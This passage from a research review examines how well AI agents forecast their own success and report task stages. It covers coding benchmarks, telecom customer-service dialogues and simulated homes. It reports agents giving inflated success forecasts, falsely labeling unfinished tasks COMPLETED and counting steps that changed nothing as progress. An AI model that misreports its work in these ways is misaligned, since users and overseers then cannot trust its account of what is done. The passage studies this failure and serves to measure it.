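| GPT | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Of the 18 average forecasts, only Claude's at 75% of the steps was below the actual success rate. The errors on individual tasks also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks gave a chance of success of at least 70%, while only 11% of those for solved tasks gave one below 30%.

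To test whether models favor their own work, the researchers had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini, so the ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, although both models were far too optimistic.

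The AUROCs are low, so these forecasts discriminate poorly between success and failure. Better discrimination could make them useful despite their poor calibration, as with agent B in the first section. Brackets give 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.62 [0.50, 0.75] | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 [0.46, 0.70] | 0.55 [0.42, 0.68] |
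| Gemini | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 [0.43, 0.70] |
| Claude | 0.64 [0.49, 0.78] | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 [0.42, 0.67] | 0.64 [0.51, 0.76] |

Only one of the reported intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The intervals are wide because 100 tasks yield few successes, only 22 for Gemini.

The forecasts were so inflated that they were less accurate than using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task, as the constant forecaster in the first section does. That constant forecast would get a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' best scores before or after the work were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

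All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than they did afterward with the ordinary review prompt, even though a finished patch provides more information than a task description. None of the differences is statistically significant, and three independent models would all differ in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time, so their agreement adds little evidence. In simulated homes, however, Yang and colleagues found that judgments after the run were more accurate than forecasts before it.

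Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45% and pointed out that the setting's correct name would be hard to find without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the reviewer called the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. People make a similar mistake when an answer feels right because it comes to mind easily, although one example can't show that agents generally do the same.

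### Falling confidence that carried no information

During the run, forecasts of success fell for 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. At every checkpoint, the average forecast for runs that later succeeded was within five percentage points of the average for runs that later failed. Claude's forecasts fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones, so stopping its runs when confidence fell would have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

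Claude's average then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% after the work. Much of this jump may come from the difference in what the reader saw. At the checkpoints, it saw an unfinished run with all its errors and dead ends, and it was prompted to look for signs of confusion. Afterwards, it saw only a tidy patch. The checkpoint forecasts may also be low because the reader gave weight to the current state of the task. With a quarter of the steps left, the fix may not exist yet, even if the run is going well.

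The forecasts fell as the record grew, so the models were probably responding to the record's content rather than its length. This counts against a simple version of the cue-based view from the section on feeling of knowing, in which a longer record makes an agent report more progress.

The AUROCs also don't show whether any of these forecasts could distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. Each model contributed only one run per task, so a forecaster that could only recognize hard tasks would still score well.

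In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded coding runs to test separately how well success can be predicted across different tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. They trained statistical models and a small language model to predict success from the first part of a run, so the results concern outside predictors, not agents' own reports. In the main dataset, agents had already run tests within the first 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in 88% of runs. Adding this early record modestly improved the ranking of outcomes across tasks, but the AUROC for attempts at the same task was about 0.50, no better than chance.

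The researchers then calculated what would have happened if a developer had stopped unpromising runs and restarted them within the same token limit. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. Restarting discards everything the agent has learned about the code, so acting on a forecast helps only if the forecast is quite accurate.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

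Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary review prompt told the reviewer to estimate the probability that a patch was correct. Their alternative prompt told the reviewer to find problems first, such as unusual inputs the patch did not handle, and then estimate that probability.

A task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, shows how this can help. A search result was missing an identifier, and the agent's patch added it to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found that this matched how the program handled other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

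Across the 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The original forecasts were much too high, so subtracting 12 points from each one would also have reduced the error, even if the reviewer had found nothing.

To tell a general lowering of forecasts from better detection of failures, the researchers compared how far the forecasts fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed:

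| | Average fall, passing patches | Average fall, failing patches | p-value of the difference | AUROC before and after the change of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the patch worked. A standard statistical correction, which uses past outcomes to convert stated probabilities into realistic ones, lowered the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. But as with agent A in the first section, such a correction doesn't improve how well the forecasts distinguish successes from failures.

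For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell further on failing patches than on passing ones, as they should if the reviewers found real bugs. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the evidence that the prompt adds information is suggestive at best. The prompt also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. Recalibration can fix a general bias more cheaply, so the extra cost is worthwhile only if the prompt really makes reviewers better at telling passing patches from failing ones.

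With the bug-finding prompt, the three models also made fewer wrong predictions in common. Before the work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so all three were wrong on about 76 of the 100 tasks. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and 38% of the shared predictions were correct, so all three were wrong on about 27. Asking several models for a forecast therefore gives little protection against error when all of them are too optimistic.

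### Agents that grew more confident as they worked

Two months before Kaddour and colleagues' study appeared, Barkan, Black and Sourbut reported a different trend in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of real programming problems, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent itself estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. It gave one more estimate after submitting its solution.

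The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. All ten were overconfident. Every version of Claude Sonnet became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. The instructions told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task, so a lack of emphasis on accuracy doesn't explain the result.

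Discrimination, measured by AUROC, changed differently across models. In four of the ten cases, all OpenAI models, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence increased quickly on tasks they would solve. Their confidence then increased more slowly on tasks they would fail, which lowered AUROC below its starting level by the later steps. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reflected on the submitted answer. Models with reasoning did no better than models without it on overconfidence or discrimination.

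### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in several ways that could each affect the direction of the trend.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which would normally see its earlier estimates before giving the next one. An agent that has just written "85%" may be less likely to write "40%" than a fresh reader that has given no earlier estimate. The fresh reader was also told to look for signs of confusion, whereas the working agent was told it had more tool calls than the task strictly needed.

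How the studies averaged their forecasts also matters. Kaddour and colleagues placed checkpoints at fixed fractions of each run, so every mid-run forecast concerned unfinished work. Barkan and colleagues averaged by the number of tool calls, and if an agent submitted its solution after 30 calls, they carried its last estimate forward to all later calls. Their averages for later calls therefore include many runs that had already ended, and an agent that has just decided to submit is probably fairly confident. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts were much higher for finished work than for work at the 75% mark.

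Task difficulty may also contribute. An agent on an easier benchmark meets fewer obstacles, so its record gives less reason for doubt. The studies also used different versions of the models.

A third experiment makes it unlikely that who reports the confidence is all that determines whether it rises or falls. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models rate their own confidence at every step while they searched the web for answers to difficult questions. Although these agents were rating their own work, their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, still far above their success rate of about 31%. For one model, the researchers also collected ratings through a separate call after each step. Like the ratings it gave while working, these distinguished successful runs from failed ones only weakly until near the end.

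The kind of task made a larger difference. On the research questions, the average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through but reached 0.85 at the end. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work on a computer's command line, three of the models already had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that agents can abandon a line of search without consequences, so their confidence in it is a poor predictor of whether their final answer will be correct. On BrowseComp, one of the sets of research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction. Commands on a computer have lasting effects, so early mistakes are more likely to matter later. People who feel far from a solution shortly before an insight are like the searching agents, because their current approach is not the one that will produce the answer.

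Asking an agent to report its uncertainty while it works may lower its chance of success, a risk that Kaddour and colleagues avoided. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for such reports. Average success fell from 28.6% to 27.8% and then 27.0% as the prompts asked for more. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but it raises the same concern as warmth ratings that interrupt a person's work.

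Researchers could find out which difference matters by asking the working agent and a fresh copy of it the same question at the same points in the same runs.

### Sensible decisions based on inflated estimates

A wrong forecast does harm only if it affects what an agent or user does. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was told whether its solution was correct.

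A model that succeeds with probability p can expect to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars from a contract. If it estimates p at 80%, a contract seems worth 60 cents on average. But the researchers chose the tasks so that exactly half were within the models' ability, which means that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more and was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, which raised its profits. Its stated probabilities of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. All the models remained overconfident and still forecast success on more than half of the tasks after repeated failures.

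Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' stated probabilities. Their main evidence is that nearly all decisions fit a simple rule, in which a model accepts if its stated probability is above a threshold and declines otherwise. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers picked the threshold that best fitted each model's decisions at each level of profit. The models also wrote the probability and the decision in the same reply, so a model may have chosen one to match the other.

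The researchers also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. Let u(w) be the value of having earned w dollars so far. A model at its threshold p is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

p × (u(w + 1) − u(w)) = (1 − p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

They report that u rises with profit for every model, as it should for a rational one. But the equation guarantees this, because if p is between 0 and 1 and one extra dollar has positive value, every other extra dollar must too. The useful evidence is therefore the consistency of the threshold.

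Even so, the result suggests that the problem was in what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, rather than control. The models' decisions followed their estimates reasonably well, but the estimates were too optimistic. The college students who stopped studying an item when they felt sure of it had the same problem. More accurate estimates should improve such decisions without any change in how the models make them.

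### Better instructions, more reasoning and a way to check

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested which changes to an agent's setup reduce overestimation. Their agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. In some setups, the agent had to predict its own score before submitting. The researchers measured overestimation as the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by the gap between what the specialist model could achieve and what the language model could achieve alone.

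The agents received one of four levels of help: none, the name of the right specialist model, instructions for running it, or a full recipe. More help reduced overestimation, and the full recipe reduced it most. It made virtually no difference whether the agents wrote no reasoning, discarded it after each step or kept it throughout the run. This agrees with Barkan and colleagues' results for reasoning models.

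Information may reduce overestimation for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the full recipe reached the reference score. When results hardly vary and are close to the best available, agents have less room to overestimate them.

Asking the agents to check their work did little. In two of the models, the share of runs that compared an answer with some reference rose only from 19% to 22% between the weakest and the strongest instruction, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. A tool that scored the current answer worked much better. It cut the average overestimation of one medium-sized Qwen model from 0.093 to 0.002 on the three main tasks. The tool supplied the true score, so the agent only had to read it, just as agents with a clock only had to read the elapsed time. Few real tasks come with such a tool, but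 a partial check, such as a small set of examples with known answers, could serve the same purpose. Another approach is to train agents to forecast their failures, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*

### Results from newer models

Some newer models overestimate themselves less. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated its score by 0.016 on average, while the largest Qwen model overestimated its score by 0.092. Large errors in opposite directions can still average out to nearly zero, and these figures concern predicted scores on three scientific tasks, not the probability that software will work.

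Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide a closer comparison with the coding studies. They asked models to forecast their success from the task description alone, then ran each model 32 times on every task to measure how often it succeeded, which a single run can't show. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and two small ones that can run on a personal device.

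| | Success, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark by almost as much as their success rates fell, so the forecasts did reflect the added difficulty, but they were too high on both benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2's average forecast was about 77%, higher than the forecasts GPT and Claude made before starting work in February's study. Its overconfidence was smaller only because it solved more of the tasks. Models may therefore look better calibrated on a benchmark as they improve at it, then become just as overconfident again on harder work.

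The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task that involved setting up a secure connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, but Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful.

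## Reporting the stage of a task in customer-service dialogues

Reporting the current stage of a task should be easier than forecasting success, because it concerns only what has already happened rather than an outcome nobody knows yet. The agent has to report only whether anything has changed and whether any work remains. Wang and colleagues, who described the telecom run that stopped at 27.5 Mbps, also tested whether agents can report their stage correctly throughout a conversation.

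They used the telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model plays a customer whose phone has a fault, such as missing mobile data. The agent can change the company's records, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through checks and repairs. A program scores each of the 114 tasks as a success or failure by checking the final state, for example whether the phone has a connection.

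### Four labels and a replayed conversation

Wang and colleagues added one instruction telling the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels. The table shows an invented example in which the customer's phone is in airplane mode and their account has roaming switched off.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | Still gathering information | The agent asks what the phone displays |
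| READY | About to act, nothing changed yet | The agent says it will switch roaming on |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is not done | Roaming is on, airplane mode is too |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains | Mobile data works |

To find the right label, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state before looking at the agent's label. The state shows whether anything has changed but not whether the agent has enough information to act, so the program accepts either NEEDS_INFO or READY before the first change. This makes the early reports easier to get right, since an agent that always wrote READY would score 100% before that change and 0% afterwards.

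### Wrong in the middle, then wrong at the end

Eleven models worked through all 114 tasks. Four gave a label in at most about 10% of the messages that required one, and the other seven in at least 93%. The table shows how often five of those seven gave the right label.

| | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
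| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 scored far below the 25% expected from random labels mid-task, so their errors were systematic. The five models that were weakest mid-task mostly understated their progress. Of their wrong labels, 82–90% were for a stage the task had already passed, and the rest were COMPLETED. Coding agents made the opposite error in their forecasts, as did the agents that overstated their progress on household tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

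The models may have used the labels to describe what they were doing at that moment. An agent that has fixed one fault and is asking about the next is gathering information in the everyday sense, although the right label is POST_OBS. The distribution of errors fits this reading. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got every mid-task label wrong in 76% of the conversations about picture messages, which often involve several faults, compared with 41% of those about lost service. (These figures cover conversations with at least two mid-task labels.)

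This reading doesn't justify using the label READY mid-task, because READY by definition means that nothing has changed. GPT-5.5 used it for both mid-task labels in one conversation and still solved the task. Wang and colleagues count NEEDS_INFO and READY together, so their totals don't show how many of the errors were READY labels. An agent can also see its earlier labels and may repeat them. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 22% in the first fifth of the mid-task period to 7% in the last. That is consistent with repetition, but longer conversations also tend to involve harder tasks.

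GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labeled the stage correctly 74–100% of the time mid-task, but marked a finished task as finished only 48–64% of the time. When they mislabeled a finished task, they always chose an earlier stage. Some of these errors came from the 20 tasks that end with a transfer to a human employee, which a model may not treat as completed. GPT-6 Astra did not write COMPLETED after any of its 18 transfers. On the other tasks, it had 42 opportunities to write COMPLETED before the customer had said something like "it works", and never did.

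Waiting for the customer is often reasonable, because the agent usually learns the state of the phone from the customer, whereas the replay reads it directly. If a repair has worked but the customer hasn't checked yet, the scoring counts POST_OBS as an error even though the agent has no grounds for writing COMPLETED. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that false claims of success made up only 3% of failures in telecom, compared with 45–48% in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The customer's ability to check may help explain this difference.

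GPT-6 Astra's errors are safer than GPT-4.1's for software that stops when it reads COMPLETED. GPT-4.1 gave about 700 wrong mid-task labels, and at least a tenth of them were COMPLETED, so it reported completion falsely more than 60 times and correctly only 32 times. GPT-6 Astra missed half of the completions but never wrote COMPLETED mid-task.

### Correct labels that the software could not read

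GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, a format for structured data, so the scoring program did not find the label in the expected place. Under the original scoring rule, the model scored 0% at every stage. The table uses the scores Wang and colleagues obtained after removing the wrapper. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score from 29% to 42%.

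A developer whose program reads the labels needs the strict score, because the program can't use a label it can't find. Anyone studying whether the model can identify what stage it has reached needs the other score.

### A scripted test that separates four kinds of failure

Researchers can't choose when a report is due in real conversations, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. They wrote the conversation up to each checkpoint, including the assistant's earlier messages, and fixed the right answer before the model replied. Each scenario has four checkpoints where the model should give a label, one for each stage, and another where it should call a tool instead.

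In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The meeting has been moved. A correct reply says that the notifications are next and adds the label for an unfinished task. The scoring distinguishes four ways to fail:

- Acting instead of reporting: the model calls the tool that notifies the participants.
- Omission: it says that the notifications are next but gives no label.
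- Bad format: it leaves out part of the label's required markup.
- Wrong value: it gives a readable label for the wrong stage.

The table shows the share of fully correct replies from the seven models in the main experiment.

| | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32% | 19% | 16% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 6% | 14% | 75% |
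| GLM-5.1 | 63% | 4% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 58% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 1% | 3% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 1% | 5% | 55% |

Most of these models did badly in the middle of the task, as the older models had on τ²-bench, but this time the main reason was that they failed to give a valid label. Wrong values made up less than 14% of replies after the first step and less than 2% at the other stages. In a second batch of tests at the two middle checkpoints, the models called a tool instead 48% of the time, omitted the label 25% of the time and formatted it badly 11% of the time. Only 11% of replies were fully correct.

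The experiment produced tens of thousands of replies, but they come from only 12 short scenarios, so their number is weak evidence that the results would carry over to other tasks. The dip reappeared in all nine models that Wang and colleagues tested on English translations of the original Chinese scenarios. The caution at the end of a task didn't appear in StageIF, where Claude Opus 5 was right 99% of the time at the "finished" checkpoint, compared with 64% after completion on τ²-bench. In StageIF, the tool results show that the last step succeeded, so the model doesn't have to wait for a customer to confirm it.

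### Why a missing label is not a mistaken belief

A model that notifies the participants without reporting first acts as if it knows that the meeting has been moved and the notifications haven't been sent. It may have broken a different rule, because the instructions also told it to confirm consequential steps with the user. Some models tend to act at these points even without the instruction about labels. When the researchers removed it, two of nine models still wrote a reply at only about half of the checkpoints before completion.

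A model that omits the label but writes "next, I'll notify the participants" has still stated the stage correctly. Wang and colleagues checked whether replies without labels contained the content the task required, and 91–100% did, depending on the model.

They also asked three models that had omitted the label directly about the stage, and the answers were right 98% of the time. This shows that an omitted label doesn't imply a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the models could tell the four stages apart, because the right answer was NEEDS_INFO in every case, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

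Wrong values were much more persistent than omissions. In a separate test, six models that had wrongly written COMPLETED were asked the same direct question, and they answered COMPLETED again all 820 times. Even with the earlier label deleted from the conversation, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct. A wrong value is therefore better evidence than an omission that the model misjudged the stage, although a model that consistently misunderstands the label would also repeat it.

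Extra labels are ambiguous too. After a model had finished the task and reported it, the scripted user said thanks. The instructions no longer called for a label, but six of nine models gave one every time. Repeating COMPLETED breaks the rule about when to report, but the statement is still true. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar habit when testing whether models act on a standing instruction without being prompted. More reasoning made models better at remembering to act, but could also lead them to give reminders when none were needed.

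### Monitoring or instruction following?

Wang and colleagues added a line to the conversation that stated the stage, which should have helped any model that had lost track of it. The share of correct replies rose by at most 4 percentage points on any model. By comparison, the six models with a clear gap scored 29–89 points lower before completion than at the end. Asking for one fixed label at every stage, which requires no judgment, didn't help either. StageIF therefore seems to measure mostly whether a model reports the stage at all, and only to a small extent whether it can identify the stage.

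Forgetting the instruction explains part of the problem. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right later moment "prospective memory", and *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) applied the idea to formatting instructions. Models followed these instructions less often when they also had to answer questions or solve math problems, and compliance dropped most for instructions about the end of a reply. Making the instruction more prominent and repeating it at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%. In StageIF, a reminder reduced omissions at the two middle checkpoints from 25% to 17%, but it did not much change how often the models called a tool instead of reporting.

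The models could also follow a simpler reporting instruction. When Wang and colleagues asked for a label only once, at the end of the task, nine models complied 99% of the time. When they asked for a label at every stage, average compliance was 57%. The difference came almost entirely from the earlier stages, because 98% of the labels due at the end were still correct. By then, there is no tool call left for the model to make instead of reporting.

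Knowing the state of a task is also not enough to act on it correctly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave an agent a procurement project and had a scripted user request the steps out of order. In the smaller of two project sizes, a Qwen model working without step-by-step reasoning completed 38% of projects with no errors. An always accurate checklist, which in Nelson and Narens's terms supplied the monitoring but left the control to the model, raised the rate to 55%. An unverified status list that the agent kept itself did better, at 70%. Telling the model at each turn what the state implied, such as "already done", raised the rate to 84%, and software that blocked invalid actions raised it to 98%. With reasoning switched on, the differences were much smaller.

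### When the label changes and the task does not

In one intervention, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the second step after the first step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, so COMPLETED was still wrong. Across nine models, this change raised the share of replies with a false COMPLETED from 6.2% to 64.4%.

Part of the increase came from more reporting of any kind, since a model with no tool to call is more likely to write a reply. The share of replies with a label rose from 31% to 76%. But the share of labels that were a false COMPLETED also rose, from about 20% before the intervention to 85% afterwards.

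The models may have taken COMPLETED to mean "I have nothing left to do". The instructions defined it as "the task is finished", but when another system is responsible for the rest, a model could take "the task" to mean its own part. When several agents share a job, one agent's COMPLETED may therefore not show whether the user's request is complete. A follow-up with eight models tested the two changes separately. Removing the tool produced more correct labels and more false ones, while the effect of reassigning the step differed between models.

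### What a reporting duty costs

Wang and colleagues then let the agents' labels affect the run. In one setup, the software ended the session if a reply had no label or was labeled COMPLETED. In the other, the agents were not told about labels, and a reply without a tool call returned the conversation to the user. Eight models attempted each of the 12 scenarios six times per setup. They finished 40.8% of tasks with labels and 53.8% without, a difference of 13.0 percentage points (95% interval 7.1 to 19.4).

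In the first setup, 22.7% of runs ended because the agent left out the label, and 1.6% ended because it falsely reported that the task was complete. The program could instead ask for a missing label and let the session continue. It's unclear from this experiment how much that would help, because the setup with labels also had longer instructions, which may have affected how well the agent did the task.

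The effect of labels also varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-35B finished 2 of 72 tasks with labels and 51 without, and leaving it out reduces the average gap from 13 points to about 5. Qwen3.5-122B did better with labels, finishing 50 tasks compared with 32 without.

In a third setup, the software checked the state of the task and, if work remained, sent the agent a message to continue. The agents finished 81.1% of tasks when this message also let them use default values for missing details, as the user's messages did in the other two setups. Without that permission, they finished 40.8%, no more than in the setup with labels. Software that detects unfinished work can keep an agent from stopping early, but the agent still needs enough information to continue.

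Asking for a label doesn't necessarily make the work worse. Wang and colleagues compared replies with and without the instruction and found no clear change in the quality of the visible answer on six of nine models, an improvement on two and a 6.5-point drop on one. Performance can suffer more when the agent bases its next action on its own report. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, had agents in a simulated online store estimate their progress before each action and use the estimate to choose that action. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available color for one it had already selected. Made-up estimates also lowered success, so the loss may come partly from adding any such text to the prompt.

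When the agents saw examples from earlier runs, with progress estimates written after those runs had ended, their success rose above the original level, to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with made-up estimates raised it to 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the gain came from seeing the earlier runs themselves.

The required format can itself reduce accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that merely asking for a structured format such as JSON made open-weight models less accurate, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the lost accuracy. Developers could likewise request stage labels in a separate call after the agent has chosen its action.

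## Progress judgments by agents in simulated homes

In the telecom tasks, an agent could learn about the phone by asking the customer. A household robot has to look at the result of each action itself, and an action can fail without producing an error message. Researchers study this problem in simulated homes, where a program can read the true state of every object but the agent sees only what is visible from where it stands.

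Yang and colleagues built EmbodiedMonitor to check an agent's judgments before, during and after a task. The key example in the first section comes from this work. They tested eight multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to longer jobs such as washing one's face and then eating bread. An agent had 2 to 15 rounds per task and could take up to one action per round.

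### Checkable conditions and hidden disturbances

EmbodiedMonitor defines each task as a set of conditions that a program can check. Some conditions are requirements, which make up the goal, and others are prerequisites, which the agent needs only along the way. If the task is to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down, a clean floor and a seated agent are requirements, while holding the mop is a prerequisite. Picking up the mop counts as progress, and dropping it too early counts as regression.

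The program also interferes with the agent's actions through 17 possible disturbances, such as making the agent drop an object, ignoring an attempt to open a door, or stopping a walk early. When the situation allows a disturbance, one occurs with 80% probability, up to two or three per run. About half of the runs had none. The agent gets no message about a disturbance, but it can usually notice one in the next image or in a text record that lists the agent's posture, what it is holding, and the state of the objects in view.

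The agent makes four kinds of judgment during the same run:

| Judgment | When | What the agent reports | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Before the first action and in each round | The requirements it expects to meet by the end | The list matches the state at the end |
| Current progress | In each round | The requirements met now | The list matches the current state |
| Effect of the last step | In each round after an action | Progress, no change or regression | The category matches the change in conditions |
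| Review | After the run | The requirements it met | The list matches the state at the end |

An agent that is right about four out of five requirements gets no credit for its list, so Yang and colleagues also compare the share of requirements the agent lists as met with the share it has actually met. The agent states its confidence in each judgment.

### Progress estimates got worse while forecasts improved

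In the early rounds, the agents estimated their current progress fairly accurately. In the late rounds, all eight models overestimated it, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points on average. By contrast, the models that did worst mid-task in the telecom tests by Wang and colleagues mostly underestimated their progress.

The models' forecasts of the final outcome, by contrast, fell as they worked. Before starting, they expected to meet nearly every requirement. All eight judged the outcome more accurately in the review after the run than in their first forecast, though the reviews were still too optimistic on average.

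Yang and colleagues attribute the first trend to the amount of checking required. At the start, an agent has met no requirements, so an empty list is usually right. Later, some requirements are met and others aren't, and the agent has to check whether its latest action worked and whether earlier results still hold. If it has attempted three requirements and judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole list is right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Forecasts, by contrast, get easier as the task goes on because fewer uncertain actions remain.

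This explains why the agents made more mistakes, but not why the mistakes were mostly in one direction. That may be partly due to the test itself. Every disturbance leaves less done than the agent intended, so an agent that assumes its actions work will overestimate its progress. The published results don't separate runs with disturbances from runs without them. The early and late reports also cover somewhat different tasks, because some runs were too short to have every stage.

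The two trends are less contradictory than they seem, because little can still change near the end of a run, so current progress and the final outcome are almost the same. Forecasts of the final outcome started much too high and fell, while estimates of current progress started near zero and rose too quickly, and both ended above the true values.

### Counting a step that changed nothing

When judging single steps, the models usually recognized real progress, but they also often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. These errors account for much of the false progress. For all eight models, a report of progress was less likely to be correct than a report of no change, and their confidence didn't reflect the difference.

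In one run, the task was to wash and then eat bread. The agent picked up an eggplant and reported progress with 99% confidence. It then ate the eggplant, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress again with 96% confidence. Yang and colleagues sorted such errors into four groups:

- The agent acted on the wrong object, as with the eggplant. This accounted for 71% of the false progress reports from GPT-6 Luna and 67% of those from DeepSeek's model.
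- It acted on a relevant object without meeting the condition. One agent had to close a door and then sit down, and counted sitting down while the door was still open. Errors of this kind made up 54% of the false progress reports from GPT-6.1 Terra.
- It counted preparation or searching, such as opening a cabinet that might contain bread.
- It counted something that was already true, such as being close enough to a chair before and after a move.

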